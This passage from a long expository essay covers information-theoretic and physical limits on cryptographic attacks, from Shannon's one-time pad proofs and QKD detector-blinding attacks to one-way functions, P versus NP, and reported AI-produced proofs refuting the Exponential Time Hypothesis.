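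A defender can require two independently written checkers to accept the same proof. This helps, but the attacker can look for flaws in both. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the July flaw in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda, a separate checker. One of the false proofs from September got past both because they had the same mistake. But a checker can be far smaller than the programs whose proofs it examines, and it rarely has to change. The developers published a fix for the Collatz flaw an hour after receiving the report. If it is possible to find every flaw in any kind of software, a small proof checker is one of the most likely candidates.

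## Limits that hold against any intelligence

The proofs in the previous section are about what a program does. Other proofs show that no attacker could succeed, whatever their intelligence or equipment. These proofs rest either on information the attacker lacks or on the laws of physics.

### A cipher that reveals nothing

A courier learns nothing from a letter that the merchant has enciphered with a one-time pad. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a paper from 1949, turned this idea into a definition. He assumed an attacker who knows the design of the cipher and has unlimited time and manpower. The attacker starts with some idea of how likely each message is. The cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the enciphered text never changes those probabilities. For every message m and every enciphered text c,

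P(m | c) = P(m)

where P(m | c) is the probability of m once the attacker has seen c.

A one-letter message is enough to show why the one-time pad meets this definition. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. The merchant picks a key at random from the same 26 numbers and adds it to her letter m, starting again from A if she passes Z. Whatever her letter is, exactly one key turns it into a given c, so

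P(c | m) = 1/26

This is the same for every letter, so the overall probability of c is also 1/26. Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence then gives

P(m | c) = P(m) × P(c | m) / P(c) = P(m) × (1/26) / (1/26) = P(m)

Suppose the courier knows that the letter will be B for "buy" or S for "sell", and thinks "buy" has a 90% chance. He intercepts a Q. The message was B if the key was 15 and S if the key was 24. The merchant was equally likely to pick either key, so the courier still thinks "buy" has a 90% chance.

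For a longer message, the merchant picks a new key number for each letter, and the courier is no better off. Greater intelligence can improve only his initial estimate, for instance if he works out from market prices that she will probably buy. He does learn that she has sent something, so Shannon proposed sending an enciphered blank message whenever there is no real one to send.

### Why the key has to be so long

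Shannon proved that no cipher with a short key can give the same guarantee. If the courier intercepts an enciphered text c, perfect secrecy requires that every message still be possible, so for each message some key must turn it into c. The same key cannot turn two messages into c, because the merchant's partner would be unable to tell which one she meant. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. If there were 1,000 possible messages and only 999 keys, a courier who tried every key on c would get at most 999 messages and could rule out the rest.

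Shannon also measured uncertainty. If the possibilities have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, their uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + ...)

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and the courier's 90-to-10 guess about "buy" or "sell" has about 0.47 bits. Write M for the message, K for the key and C for the enciphered text, and let H(M | C) be the average uncertainty about the message for someone who has seen C. Perfect secrecy then requires the key to be at least as uncertain as the message:

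H(M) = H(M | C) ≤ H(M, K | C) = H(K | C) ≤ H(K)

Each step has a simple reason:

1. H(M) equals H(M | C) because seeing C reveals nothing about the message.
2. Adding the key to the list of unknowns cannot reduce the uncertainty.
3. Anyone who has C and the key can read the message, so all the remaining uncertainty is about the key.
4. Seeing C cannot increase the average uncertainty about the key.

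The one-time pad uses no more key than necessary. A random number from 0 to 25 carries about 4.7 bits of uncertainty, the most a letter can carry.

Shannon showed how quickly a key shorter than the message fails. In a Caesar cipher, the sender adds the same key number to every letter, so there are only 26 possible keys, however long the message. For a one-letter message, this is a one-time pad. Shannon took a piece of English that began "creas", from the middle of "increases", and calculated the probability an attacker would give the correct reading after intercepting each letter. It was about 3% after one letter, 4% after two, 11% after three, 37% after four and practically 100% after five.

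A longer key only increases the amount of encrypted text an attacker needs to identify the message. English is partly predictable, and Shannon estimated that each letter provides about 2.3 bits for ruling out wrong keys. With a 128-bit key, about 55 letters (128 / 2.3 ≈ 55) are therefore typically enough to leave only one sensible reading. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find that reading, so only the amount of work needed to find it protects longer messages. Shannon thought perfect secrecy suited correspondence between the highest levels of command and cases where only a few messages are possible. He considered the amount of key it requires a disadvantage for anyone who sends many messages.

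### Venona

In the 1940s, Soviet diplomats and spies enciphered messages by turning them into numbers with a codebook and adding numbers from a one-time pad. According to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a history from the US National Security Agency, American analysts believed the system was unbreakable and made no serious effort against it until February 1943. But the company that made the KGB's pads, under pressure as the German army advanced on Moscow, had produced about 35,000 duplicate pages. The duplicates went to users who were far apart, to make the weakness harder to exploit.

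Reusing a key is dangerous because an attacker can cancel it out. If the same key k enciphers two messages, subtracting one enciphered text from the other gives

c1 − c2 = (m1 + k) − (m2 + k) = m1 − m2

Suppose a careless merchant enciphers SEND and HELP with the same four key numbers. The courier subtracts the second ciphertext from the first and gets 11, 0, 2, 14, whatever the key was. If he guesses that the first message is SEND, subtracting these numbers from it gives HELP, a real word, which supports the guess. If he guesses STOP, he gets HTMB and tries something else.

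The Soviet messages were harder because the subtraction left code numbers instead of words. Richard Hallock's team found signs of reuse in October 1943, and in November 1944 Genevieve Feinstein worked out how to identify messages that shared a page. The analysts at first thought two uses of a page were too few to exploit, and they had to invent new techniques. Meredith Gardner read the first message in February 1946. Work continued until 1980, and the messages identified more than 200 people connected with Soviet military intelligence or the KGB.

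Even so, the analysts read only about 3,000 of the many thousands of messages, often only in part. Hatch (2022) notes in *Venona* that using a page twice did not guarantee that anyone could recover the text. The decryptions don't contradict Shannon's theorem, because it assumes that nobody uses a key twice, and the pad makers had violated that assumption.

### Splitting secrets and catching forgeries

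Keeping several copies of a key protects it from loss but gives a thief more places to find it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to avoid this tradeoff by dividing a secret into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it, but k − 1 pieces reveal nothing.

For k = 2, the method uses points on a line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the owner keeps only the remainders after dividing by 11. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The pieces are 10, 2 and 5. Anyone with two pieces can work out the line and find the secret, which is its value at x = 0. A thief with only the first piece knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. Exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 10, so all eleven remain equally likely. For larger k, the owner uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Suppose there are nine pieces, and any five reveal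 the secret. If a fire destroys four and a thief copies four others, the owner can still recover the secret from the five that survive, while the thief learns nothing about it.

Perfect secrecy doesn't stop an attacker from changing a message. A courier who suspects that the merchant has enciphered B can add 17 to the letter he holds, and her partner will read S. The merchant can prevent this with an authentication code, a tag that she calculates from the message and a secret key. In a simple version, she and her partner share two random numbers a and b, both smaller than a large prime p. She treats the message as a number m below p and sends the tag

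t = a × m + b

keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Even a courier who sees both m and t finds every value of a equally likely, because exactly one b fits each a. To pass off another message m', he needs the tag t + a × (m' − m), which is different for every a. His chance is therefore 1/p, no better than guessing the tag blindly. If p is close to 2^128, that is about one in 3 × 10^38.

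The merchant needs new numbers for her next message, since two tags would give the courier two equations from which to calculate a and b. But the key can be much shorter than the message if she accepts a slightly higher chance of forgery. *Open questions* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai, 2024) credits this result to Wegman and Carter.

### The energy needed to try every key

Most encrypted data relies on a short key, so it has no such guarantee. The laws of physics might still stop the attacker from trying every key. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. A memory that ends up at 1 whether it started at 0 or 1 has gone from two possible states to one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much disorder as the memory loses. At an absolute temperature T, the minimum heat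 for each erased bit is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is now Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues tested this with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring positions, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the positions, pushed the bead towards 1 and raised the barrier again. Single runs sometimes released less heat than Landauer's bound, but the average over hundreds of runs never fell below the bound, and approached it as they erased the bit more slowly.

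Suppose a computer at 300 K erases just one bit for each key it tries. The minimum energy for trying every key is then the number of keys times E:

| Key length | Number of keys | Minimum energy | How long it would take to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9.8 × 10^17 joules, or about 270 TWh | a year for 31 power stations of a gigawatt each |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3.3 × 10^56 joules | about 2.7 × 10^22 years for the Sun |

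The figure for the Sun uses a yearly output of 1.21 × 10^34 joules, taken from *The Doghouse* (Schneier, 2009). *The Doghouse* quotes a similar calculation from Schneier's 1996 textbook, which assumed an ideal computer as cold as the background radiation of space. That computer could run a 187-bit counter through all its values with the energy the Sun gives off in a year, and a 219-bit counter with the energy of a typical supernova. Schneier concluded that nobody could search for a 256-bit key until computers "are built from something other than matter and occupy something other than space."

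Thermodynamics alone does not forbid the search for a 128-bit key, but real computers would need far more energy than the theoretical minimum, Landauer's bound. Bérut and colleagues put the silicon circuits of their time at about 1,000 times that bound per operation. If such a computer took 10,000 operations to test each key, the search would need about 10^25 joules. Humanity can supply only a tiny fraction of that energy, but the Sun gives off as much in about a fortieth of a second.

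### Searching with less energy or fewer steps

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. An ordinary AND operation takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A computer can avoid this loss by keeping the inputs alongside the result. In 1973, Charles Bennett proposed a model of computing in which no operation loses information, as *Computing study refutes famous claim that 'information is physical'* (2016) recounts. Such a machine could test a key, copy it elsewhere if it worked, then run the test backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything.

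A reversible computer that ran slowly enough could in principle use arbitrarily little energy per key. Goldberg (2001) raised this objection to Schneier's argument in *Re: septillion operations per second*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. Nobody has built a reversible computer that could carry out such a search, but the energy calculation does not rule one out.

A reversible computer would still have to carry out every step of a key search. In *Cruising the stacks and finding stuff*, a 2008 mailing-list post, Jerry roughly estimated that a century-long computation could just about try every 128-bit key but would come nowhere near 256 bits. Jerry admitted to a lot of hand-waving, and the ultimate limit on speed is much higher. Quantum mechanics limits a kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10^50 changes between distinguishable states per second, even if all its mass-energy is used for computing.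 At that rate, a machine with the mass of the Earth could go through 2^256 states in under a minute, though nobody knows how to build one.

A defender can choose a key too long to search even at this limit. All the matter in the observable universe, computing at that rate since the Big Bang, would still have fallen far short of the about 10^154 steps needed to try every 512-bit key.

Quantum computers can also search in fewer steps. An algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 finds one key among N in about (π/4) × √N steps. The computer holds all the candidate keys at once, each with a number called an amplitude. The square of the amplitude is the probability of getting that key when somebody measures the machine. In each step, the computer reverses the sign of the correct key's amplitude, which it can do because it can test whether a key fits. It then reflects every amplitude in the average,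 so that one lying a certain distance below the average ends up the same distance above it. With four keys, a single step is enough:

| | Correct key | Each wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the sign change | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| After reflection in the average, 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

A measurement would give the correct key a quarter of the time at the start and every time after one step. When the number of keys, N, is large, each early step adds about 2/√N to the correct key's amplitude, so the number of steps grows with √N instead of N.

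For a 128-bit key, Grover's algorithm needs about 1.4 × 10^19 steps, which would take about 460 years at a billion steps a second. Adding machines helps less than it does in an ordinary search. If a million quantum computers each search a millionth of the keys, they finish only a thousand times sooner. For a 256-bit key, the algorithm needs about 2.7 × 10^38 steps. A reader of Schneier's post compared this to an ordinary search for a 128-bit key, and Schneier answered that such a search was impossible too. It is impossible for any computer people can build now, but the energy calculation shows that the laws of physics do not rule it out.

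Grover's algorithm finds a cipher's key only by testing keys, and mathematicians have proved that an attacker limited to such tests cannot do substantially better. Real attackers can also study how the cipher works. Shor's algorithm, for example, breaks RSA far faster than testing keys would, because it exploits the structure of the factoring problem.

### A cap on steps and a minimum number of steps

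People who call a cipher unbreakable because of its key length are combining two claims:

- No attacker can take more than a certain number of steps.
- Every method of breaking the cipher needs more steps than that.

Physics can limit how many steps an attacker takes. The energy calculation covers only one method, trying the keys one after another. Showing that a cipher is secure against any intelligence would also require a mathematical proof that every other method needs more steps than the limit allows, and nobody has proved this for the ciphers people use in practice.

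A simple substitution cipher shows how misleading that calculation can be. The merchant replaces each letter with another according to a secret table. There are about 4 × 10^26 possible tables, so the key has about 88 bits of uncertainty. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million tables a second would need trillions of years. Yet people solve these ciphers with pencil and paper. Some letters are much more common in English than others, so counting the letters in a 200-letter message rules out all but about one table in a trillion, by Shannon's estimate. The solver can then test guesses about single letters without ever trying a whole table. If each test ruled out half the remaining tables, 88 tests would be enough.

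Jerry acknowledges in his post that limits on brute force imply "absolutely nothing" about analytic attacks or side channels. Schneier made a similar point when he ridiculed Crypteto, a product with a 49,152-bit key, whose makers claimed that every bit beyond their competitors' keys made it 100% stronger. He pointed out that cryptanalysis aims to find shortcuts. A reader compared a longer key to a bigger haystack, which doesn't hide the needle any better if somebody can burn the hay.

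Shannon recognized the difficulty in 1949. He wrote that a designer must be sure no method will break the cipher easily, and that many ciphers had failed because they resisted only the methods already known. He suggested two approaches. A designer could describe the attacker's possible methods generally enough to cover them all, or could build a cipher that nobody can break without solving a problem already known to be laborious. He thought the second approach would give "a lower bound of sorts" on the work needed to break the cipher. Pommerening observes in his lecture notes, *Theoretical Security*, that apart from Shannon's theory there are still almost no mathematically proved conditions that guarantee a cipher is secure.

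### Quantum key distribution

Anyone who uses a one-time pad first has to deliver a key as long as all their future messages combined. Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two people create such a key over an optical link and detect anybody who listens in. QKD relies on the no-cloning theorem, which rules out any device that perfectly copies unknown quantum states.

A photon, or particle of light, can be polarized vertically, horizontally or along one of two diagonals. No device can copy all of these perfectly. Quantum mechanics treats a diagonal photon as an equal combination of vertical and horizontal, and a device acts on a combination by acting on each part of it. A device that copies vertical and horizontal photons perfectly would therefore turn a diagonal photon into a combination of "both vertical" and "both horizontal". Two separate diagonal photons would also include the cases in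 which one is vertical and the other horizontal, so the device would not have copied the diagonal photon.

The best-known protocol, which Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, works as follows:

1. The merchant sends single photons, each standing for a random 0 or 1. For each photon, she chooses at random whether to use the upright pair of polarizations or the diagonal pair.
2. Her partner measures each photon, choosing at random which pair to test for. The result is the merchant's bit if the choices match, and a random bit if they do not.
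3. They announce which pair they used for each photon, and discard the bits for which they chose differently.
4. They compare a sample of the remaining bits to look for errors.

An eavesdropper cannot copy the photons and wait for the announcement, so she has to measure each one as it passes. Half the time she chooses the wrong pair and sends on an altered photon, which gives the partner the wrong bit half the time. She therefore causes errors in a quarter of the bits the two users keep. The chance that 100 compared bits all agree is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Real links have some errors even without an eavesdropper, so the users correct them and then shorten the key enough to remove whatever she might have learned.

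The physics behind quantum key distribution (QKD) does not verify who is at the other end of the merchant's link. An impostor could run the protocol separately with her and with her partner, agree on a different key with each, and read everything that passes between them. The two users therefore have to authenticate their announcements. One-time authentication codes do this without any computational assumption, but the users must share a short secret before they start. Strangers therefore cannot use QKD in this form to create a shared secret, because it only turns a short shared secret into a long one.

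Digital signatures remove the need for a shared secret but make the system depend on computational hardness again. NEC and IBM Japan recently demonstrated a system that combined QKD with post-quantum key exchange. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*, the systems still identified each other with certificates based on ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum signature scheme. This dependence is limited because an attacker would have to forge a signature during the exchange. Breaking the signature scheme years later would not reveal old keys.

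### Blinded detectors

The proofs that QKD is secure also rely on assumptions about the equipment. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010) showed in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* that the detectors in two commercial systems, from ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies, could violate these assumptions.

Each detector contains a diode. When the voltage across it is high enough, a single photon sets off an avalanche of current, which the system registers as a click. At lower voltages, the current is proportional to the brightness of the light, so only a bright pulse produces a click. The researchers shone a steady laser into the detectors, and the resulting current lowered the voltage. The diodes stopped responding to single photons, but the researchers could still make them click with a bright enough pulse.

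An eavesdropper can exploit this by measuring each of the merchant's photons using a randomly chosen pair and sending the partner a bright pulse that carries the result. If the partner chose the same pair, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which clicks and records the eavesdropper's bit. If the partner chose the other pair, the pulse splits equally between the two detectors, and neither half is bright enough to cause a click. So the partner records nothing in exactly the cases where the eavesdropper would have caused errors. Losing half the bits looks normal because most photons fail to arrive or register anyway.

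The attack works perfectly only if the pulse power that always triggers either detector is less than twice a power that never triggers either. In ID Quantique's system, a pulse of 932 microwatts always caused a click and one of 647 microwatts never did. Splitting the stronger pulse in half left 466 microwatts, safely too weak to cause a click. The researchers demonstrated this control over both systems' detectors but did not build a complete eavesdropping device for either. They reported that a complete device had already worked on a 290-metre experimental link.

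The attack did not violate the no-cloning theorem. The eavesdropper disturbed the photons she measured, as quantum mechanics requires, but the blinded detectors could no longer reveal the disturbance. The security proofs assumed a receiver that measures single photons, and the laser had stopped the real receiver from doing so.

ID Quantique introduced countermeasures after the researchers warned the company, and MagiQ said it had discontinued its model. The flaw was hard to remove because bypassing the resistor that let the voltage drop in ID Quantique's system did not prevent blinding. Brighter light could still blind the diode by heating it. Yuan and colleagues proposed another way to prevent blinding. *Reply to "Avoiding the Detector Blinding Attack on Quantum Cryptography"* (2010) objected that an eavesdropper might not need to blind the detectors, since she could send her pulses just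 after the brief periods in which they respond to single photons. Later protocols close this loophole by letting an untrusted third party operate the detectors, but users must still trust their light sources.

Lydersen and colleagues saw such attacks as a sign that QKD was maturing, and noted that RSA had also faced years of attacks on its implementations. They wanted designers to eliminate the large loopholes and include the remaining imperfections in the security proofs. They acknowledged that they did not yet know how to design an unhackable detector.

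## One-way functions are hard to invert, not proved impossible to invert

Encryption with a short key relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved that such encryption cannot be secure unless one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved that they exist.

### What the definition requires

Multiplication seems to be one-way. Anyone can multiply 23 by 47 on paper by adding 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161 to get 1081. Finding the two primes from 1081 takes longer. The simplest method is to divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on, which succeeds at the ninth prime, 23. For two primes of 100 digits each, long multiplication takes about 10,000 products of single digits, but factoring the result this way would take more than 10^96 divisions. Much faster methods of factoring exist, but nobody has published one that takes polynomial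 time on an ordinary computer.

A function f is one-way if it meets two conditions:

1. Some algorithm computes f(x) in polynomial time.
2. Every polynomial-time algorithm that tries to invert f, even one that makes random choices, has a negligible chance of success on a random input.

To make the second condition exact, pick x at random from all strings of n bits and give f(x) and n to the attacker's algorithm, A. The attacker wins if A returns any input x' for which f(x') = f(x). For every such algorithm A and every constant c,

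P(A wins) < 1/n^c for all large enough n

A chance of 2^(−n) is negligible in this sense, but a chance of 1/n^10 is not, because an attacker with n^10 targets could expect to succeed against one of them.

The attacker may return any x' with f(x') = f(x). If the attacker had to find x itself, a useless function that turns every input into 0 would count as one-way, because its output reveals nothing about x. Under the actual rule, any string inverts that function. The choice of inputs also matters. If f multiplied two random whole numbers, the product would be even three times in four, and the attacker could answer with 2 and half the product. Cryptographers therefore use random primes of equal length.

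A function that is hard to invert only some of the time can still be useful. Suppose every efficient attacker fails on at least 1% of inputs. The defender can apply the function to 1,000 independent inputs and require the attacker to invert them all. An attacker who treated them separately would have at most a 0.99^1,000 chance of success, or about one in 23,000. Andrew Yao showed in the 1980s that attacking them together does not help much, so if such "weak" one-way functions exist, strong ones do too.

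The definition is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the difficulty of inverting a function grows as inputs get longer. It doesn't measure concrete security, which is the amount of computation an attack takes at the key size in use. A function could satisfy the definition even if somebody could invert it in n^(log2 n) steps, since that grows faster than any fixed power of n. For n = 128 this is 2^49 steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second would finish in less than a week.

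### The answer is still there

An attacker with unlimited time can invert any one-way function by computing f on every possible input until one gives the known output. In the example, the attacker always ends up with 23 and 47, because no other primes multiply to 1081. The product therefore leaves no uncertainty about the two primes, whereas a courier who tries every key of a one-time pad learns nothing more about the message.

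Even a proof that one-way functions exist would therefore not give perfect security in the strict sense. At best, it could guarantee near-perfect security against attackers with limited computing power.

### P and NP

A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can always solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, the number 23 is a short proof that 1081 has a factor between 2 and 30, because an algorithm can check it by division. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

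If P equals NP, there are no one-way functions. To factor 1081, whose smaller factor can be at most 32, an attacker could ask:

| Is there a factor in this range? | Answer |
|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | no |
| 17 to 24 | yes |
| 17 to 20 | no |
| 21 to 22 | no |
| 23 | yes |

Each question is in NP, so if P equalled NP the attacker could answer each one quickly. A 600-digit product would take only about 1,000 questions. The same method works for any function f that is easy to compute. The attacker asks whether some input that begins with 0 gives the output f(x), keeps the right first bit, and moves to the next. After n questions the attacker has a complete n-bit input that gives f(x). So if one-way functions exist, P and NP differ.

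P = NP would not necessarily help attackers in practice, because polynomial time can be very long. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would need 2^700 steps to find a 128-bit key, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key.

### Hard cases that nobody meets

Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would also imply that one-way functions exist. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for certain problems fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be extremely rare, and a cipher needs nearly all its keys to be hard to find. Suppose an algorithm fails on only one n-bit input in 2^(n/2). For n = 200, someone picking inputs at random would have to try about 10^30 before finding one on which it fails.

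The defender also needs hard problems whose solutions she already knows. The merchant cannot use a puzzle as a lock if she cannot solve it herself. When she multiplies primes, she creates a hard factoring problem whose answer she knows because she started with the primes.

For some problems, mathematicians have connected the difficulty of the worst case to that of the average case. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that an algorithm that solves random cases of one problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, could also approximately solve every case of certain other lattice problems. If those other problems are hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist. But those problems are probably not among the hardest in NP, so they could be easy even if P differs from NP. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan found in 2006 that the simplest way of making the same connection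 for the hardest problems in NP would contradict a widely believed conjecture.

### Why nobody has a proof

Computer scientists have proved that several familiar kinds of argument cannot separate P from NP. One kind is the relativizing argument, which still works if every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of some fixed type. Turing's proof about the halting problem is an example.

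In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that would make P equal to NP and another that would make them differ. The second can be a secret list that contains, for each length n, either one random string of that length or none. Whether the list has a string of length n is a question in NP, because anyone who is told the string can confirm it with one query. A polynomial-time program that has to search for the string can check only a tiny fraction of the 2^n candidates. The first oracle can be powerful enough to make such searching unnecessary. An argument that works the same way with any oracle would reach the same conclusion in both cases, so it cannot settle whether P equals NP.

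Many researchers turned instead to circuits, networks of simple gates that compute a function on inputs of a fixed length. If some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than any polynomial, P and NP differ. The usual strategy was to find a property that no function with a small circuit has, then show that the hard problem has it. In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that in known proofs, a random function would also have the property fairly often, and a computer could test for the property in a reasonable time, given a full table of the function's outputs (1,024 entries for a function of 10 bits). They called such proofs natural.

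They then used cryptography to show a limit of natural proofs. A designer can use a sufficiently strong one-way function to build pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but which no efficient test can tell from random functions. A natural property would be such a test, because random functions often have it and functions with small circuits never do. So if strong one-way functions exist, as cryptographers hope, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs large circuits, which would partly explain why their existence is hard to prove.

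In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson added a third barrier, which covers many arguments that use algebra to get around the first. None of the three shows that a proof is impossible, and a more intelligent mathematician might find another kind of argument.

AI systems may already have proved a related statement. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P and NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the claim using two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant of a large table, but Anthropic's paper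 claims that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the table's size.

Lean and a second checker accepted Anthropic's proof, but according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician had checked it. The paper does not settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, such as inspect single bits. Even if it did, a result about the worst case would not provide a one-way function.

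### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds, each consistent with what mathematicians could prove. He illustrated them with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem Gauss cannot solve but whose answer the teacher can show to the class.

| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or very nearly | Nothing, because Gauss can find any answer that the class could check |
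| Heuristica | NP has hard cases, but they are hard to find | Find a hard problem, after about as much work as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to find, but there are no one-way functions | Set a problem that Gauss cannot solve, without knowing the answer either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Set a hard problem and know the answer |
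| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree with a favourite pupil, in front of Gauss, on a problem that both can solve and he cannot |

For a defender, the important boundary lies between Pessiland and Minicrypt. In Pessiland and the worlds before it, no cipher with a short key is secure, and Pessiland also lacks the fast algorithms that would compensate for this. In Minicrypt, people who already share a key can encrypt and authenticate any number of messages, and digital signatures also work. Strangers can agree on a secret over an open line only in Cryptomania. Impagliazzo and Rudich showed in 1989 that nobody can get from Minicrypt to Cryptomania by using a one-way function only as a black box, without looking at how it works.

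The one-time pad works in all five worlds, but modern commerce operates as if we live in Cryptomania. A more intelligent designer could discover which world we live in but could not change the answer, because it is a mathematical fact.

### A function that is one-way if any function is

A designer does not have to discover a one-way function in order to write one down. In the 1980s, Leonid Levin showed how to construct a single function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. A simplified version works as follows:

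1. Number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Split an input of n bits into √n blocks of √n bits each.
3. Run program 1 on the first block, program 2 on the second, and so on, stopping each after n steps.
4. Output all the results.

Suppose that program number 500 computes a one-way function. Once there are at least 500 blocks, anyone who can invert the whole output can also invert that function. They put the value they want to invert in position 500, fill the other positions by running the other programs on random blocks, and invert the whole output. If program 500 is too slow to finish in n steps, a later program could compute the same function while copying a long stretch of extra input unchanged, so that the running time is short compared with the length of the input.

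Levin's function is useless in practice. A program that takes 1,000 bits to write down is numbered around 2^1,000, so the guarantee would apply only to inputs of at least about 2^2,000 bits. But the construction does show that finding a candidate is not the obstacle, because Levin's function is one-way if any function is.

### One-way functions and short programs

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed in 2020 that the existence of one-way functions is equivalent to the difficulty of a much more natural problem, computing the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string. This is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a set number of steps, such as the square of the string's length. A string of a thousand zeros has a very short program, but most 1,000-bit strings have none much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one 1,000-bit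 string in 1,024 has a program shorter than 990 bits.

A guess of about 1,000 will therefore be close for nearly every 1,000-bit string, but finding the exact value may be hard. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if, for some fixed c, every efficient algorithm gets the exact value wrong on at least 1/n^c of n-bit strings.

To prove one direction, they build a one-way function from this difficulty. The function f takes a number k and a k-bit program, runs the program for the permitted time, and returns k and the program's output. Inverting f on k and a string x means finding a k-bit program that prints x within that time. Anyone able to do this could try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first success would give the complexity of x. An attacker who inverts f on most of its outputs can also find the complexity of most random strings, because every string has a program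 not much longer than itself, so f produces each string reasonably often. So if the complexity is hard to compute, f must be at least weakly one-way, and Yao's repetition turns it into a strong one-way function.

The other direction uses a one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Every such string has a short program made up of the generator and the seed, whereas a truly random string almost certainly has none. Someone who could compute the complexity could tell the two apart and so defeat the generator. But an ordinary generator produces such a tiny share of all strings that an algorithm could compute the complexity correctly for nearly every string and still fail on all of the generator's outputs. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator whose outputs make up a larger share.

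They extended the result in 2021 to a version of complexity devised by Levin, in which a program's running time counts towards its length. One-way functions exist, at least for infinitely many input lengths, exactly when this quantity is hard to compute for algorithms that may sometimes give a wrong answer. If the algorithms may reply "don't know" but must never be wrong, the hardness is equivalent to the much weaker-looking conjecture that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices. The two kinds of hardness differ only in how the algorithms are allowed to fail, but nobody has proved that the conjecture implies that one-way functions exist.

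In 2023 Shuichi Hirahara showed that one-way functions exist if and only if two worst-case conditions hold. NP must be hard in the worst case, and approximating a generalized form of Kolmogorov complexity must be at least as hard as every problem in NP. This suggests a way to base cryptography on the worst-case hardness of NP, but nobody has proved either condition.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

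Researchers have also conjectured how quickly NP problems get harder as they get larger, and AI systems appear to have refuted one of the most widely used of these conjectures. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables satisfies every clause. Each clause has at most three variables, as in "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that an algorithm can quickly translate any problem in NP into it. With n variables, there are 2^n choices to try.

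In 1999, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in at most a constant multiple of 2^(εn) steps. If ETH is true, better algorithms might reduce the constant in the exponent, but they could not bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Hundreds of papers have used ETH to derive limits on how quickly other problems can be solved.

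On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had "proved that the ETH is false", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* quotes. Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the solutions of a formula in

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))) steps

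The exponent is n times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below εn for every fixed ε.

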